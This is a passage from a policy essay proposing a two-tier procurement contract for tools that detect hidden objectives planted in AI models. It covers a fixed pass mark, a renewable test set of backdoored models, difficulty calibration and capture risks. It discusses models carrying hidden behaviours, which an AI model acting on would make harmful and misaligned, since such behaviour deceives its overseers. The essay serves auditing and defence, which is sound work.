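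Of the texts in the table that have an official deadline, the fastest to be revised is the one that AI companies will apparently write for themselves. The incentives behind AIUC-1 are more complicated. A company that insures agents loses money if its standard misses serious faults, but if it also sells certification, an easier standard may attract more customers.

A slow process can still be captured, because large companies can more easily afford to send people to years of meetings than charities or small firms can. The selection panel for the pneumococcal committee addressed capture more directly, by giving suppliers a say in choosing the members but barring suppliers' staff from membership. The foundation could use a similar panel, on which suppliers, independent researchers and perhaps insurers would have votes but the foundation would not.

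### A fixed purpose and a renewable test

The foundation could reduce both risks by dividing its specification into two tiers. The contract would fix the purpose, the pass mark and the payment. The pass mark might require the tool to find at least 90% of hidden objectives planted in the leading models and raise a false alarm on at most 5% of clean models. The body could not change these terms, but it could renew the test set, meaning the models and the objectives planted in them.

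Some existing documents already allow details to be updated while the main text stays the same. FIPS 140-3 refers to separate NIST documents for the list of approved cryptographic methods, and NIST can update those without replacing the standard. The EU's Code of Practice directs its signatories to interpret the text in light of its purpose because AI is developing quickly. Each company must also keep its own safety framework up to date and include a log of the changes in each new version.

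The arrangement should work well for routine turnover. When a developer retires a model, the body replaces it in the test set and the supplier refits the tool. The pass mark stays at 90%, so the supplier knows its target, and the foundation doesn't pay for a tool that works only on old models.

However, a test can become harder while its pass mark stays the same. *AuditBench* showed that success depends heavily on how a model learned its hidden behaviour, so the body could make a 90% pass mark almost impossible to reach by planting objectives in a different way. To prevent this, it could first plant the new objectives in an old model and run a reference tool whose abilities it already knows. Suppose this tool finds 85% of the original objectives in the old model but only 60% of the new ones. The new objectives are then harder to find, and the body should replace some of them. If the tool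 instead finds 84% of the new ones, they are about as hard to find as the originals, and any large drop on a current model is probably due to the model.

This check is not very precise because, with 200 objectives in each set, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to seven percentage points. The body should therefore compare every new set with the original one. If it compared each set only with the previous one, small increases in difficulty could go unnoticed and add up over twelve renewals.

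The body could save money by replacing only a quarter of the set each time. It would then need 50 new altered models every three months instead of 200, and the test would change more gradually for suppliers. A tool that found 96% of the old objectives would score 92% and pass if it found 80% of the new ones, but would score 87% and fail if it found only 60% of them. But some of the test would use models up to a year old, which their developers might be about to retire.

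The two tiers also handle unforeseen changes better than a schedule does. Suppose an unlearning contract from early 2024 had fixed the purpose, a model that does not reveal certain knowledge, and let a body set the test. When reasoning models appeared, the body could have started scoring their written reasoning as well as their answers. The 14-billion-parameter model that leaked in nearly a third of its reasoning traces would then have failed, and the buyer would not have paid for it.

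The supplier in that case would have had a fair complaint, because it had already spent money designing a procedure to remove knowledge from answers when the test became harder. Its loss would be the same if the change were called a renewal. NIST's separate documents have had the same effect on cryptographic products. In 2022 NIST moved modules to the historical list for using older methods of agreeing on encryption keys, although the main standard they had met was still in force. The two tiers therefore need to come with paid refitting and a period of notice. If a new set appeared every quarter and suppliers could use each old set for six months after its replacement, no supplier would take a test published more than nine months earlier.

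Renewing the test does not help if the purpose goes out of date, as happened to part of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, or if developers refuse to let the body plant objectives in their models. The accord's external auditors may show whether companies will give outsiders that much access, but the companies will choose and pay those auditors.

If the purpose is no longer useful or achievable, the body could have the power to declare so, but it should not be able to choose a new one. After such a declaration, the foundation would cancel the contract and repay what suppliers had spent. Dalberg suggested that future vaccine commitments include preset checks that would trigger a review of their basic terms. The foundation's contract could do the same, for instance by allowing the declaration only if the body had been unable to run its test on most of the leading models for six months. Such a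 rule might sometimes keep a poor contract in force for too long, but it would prevent the foundation from cancelling just because it had lost interest.
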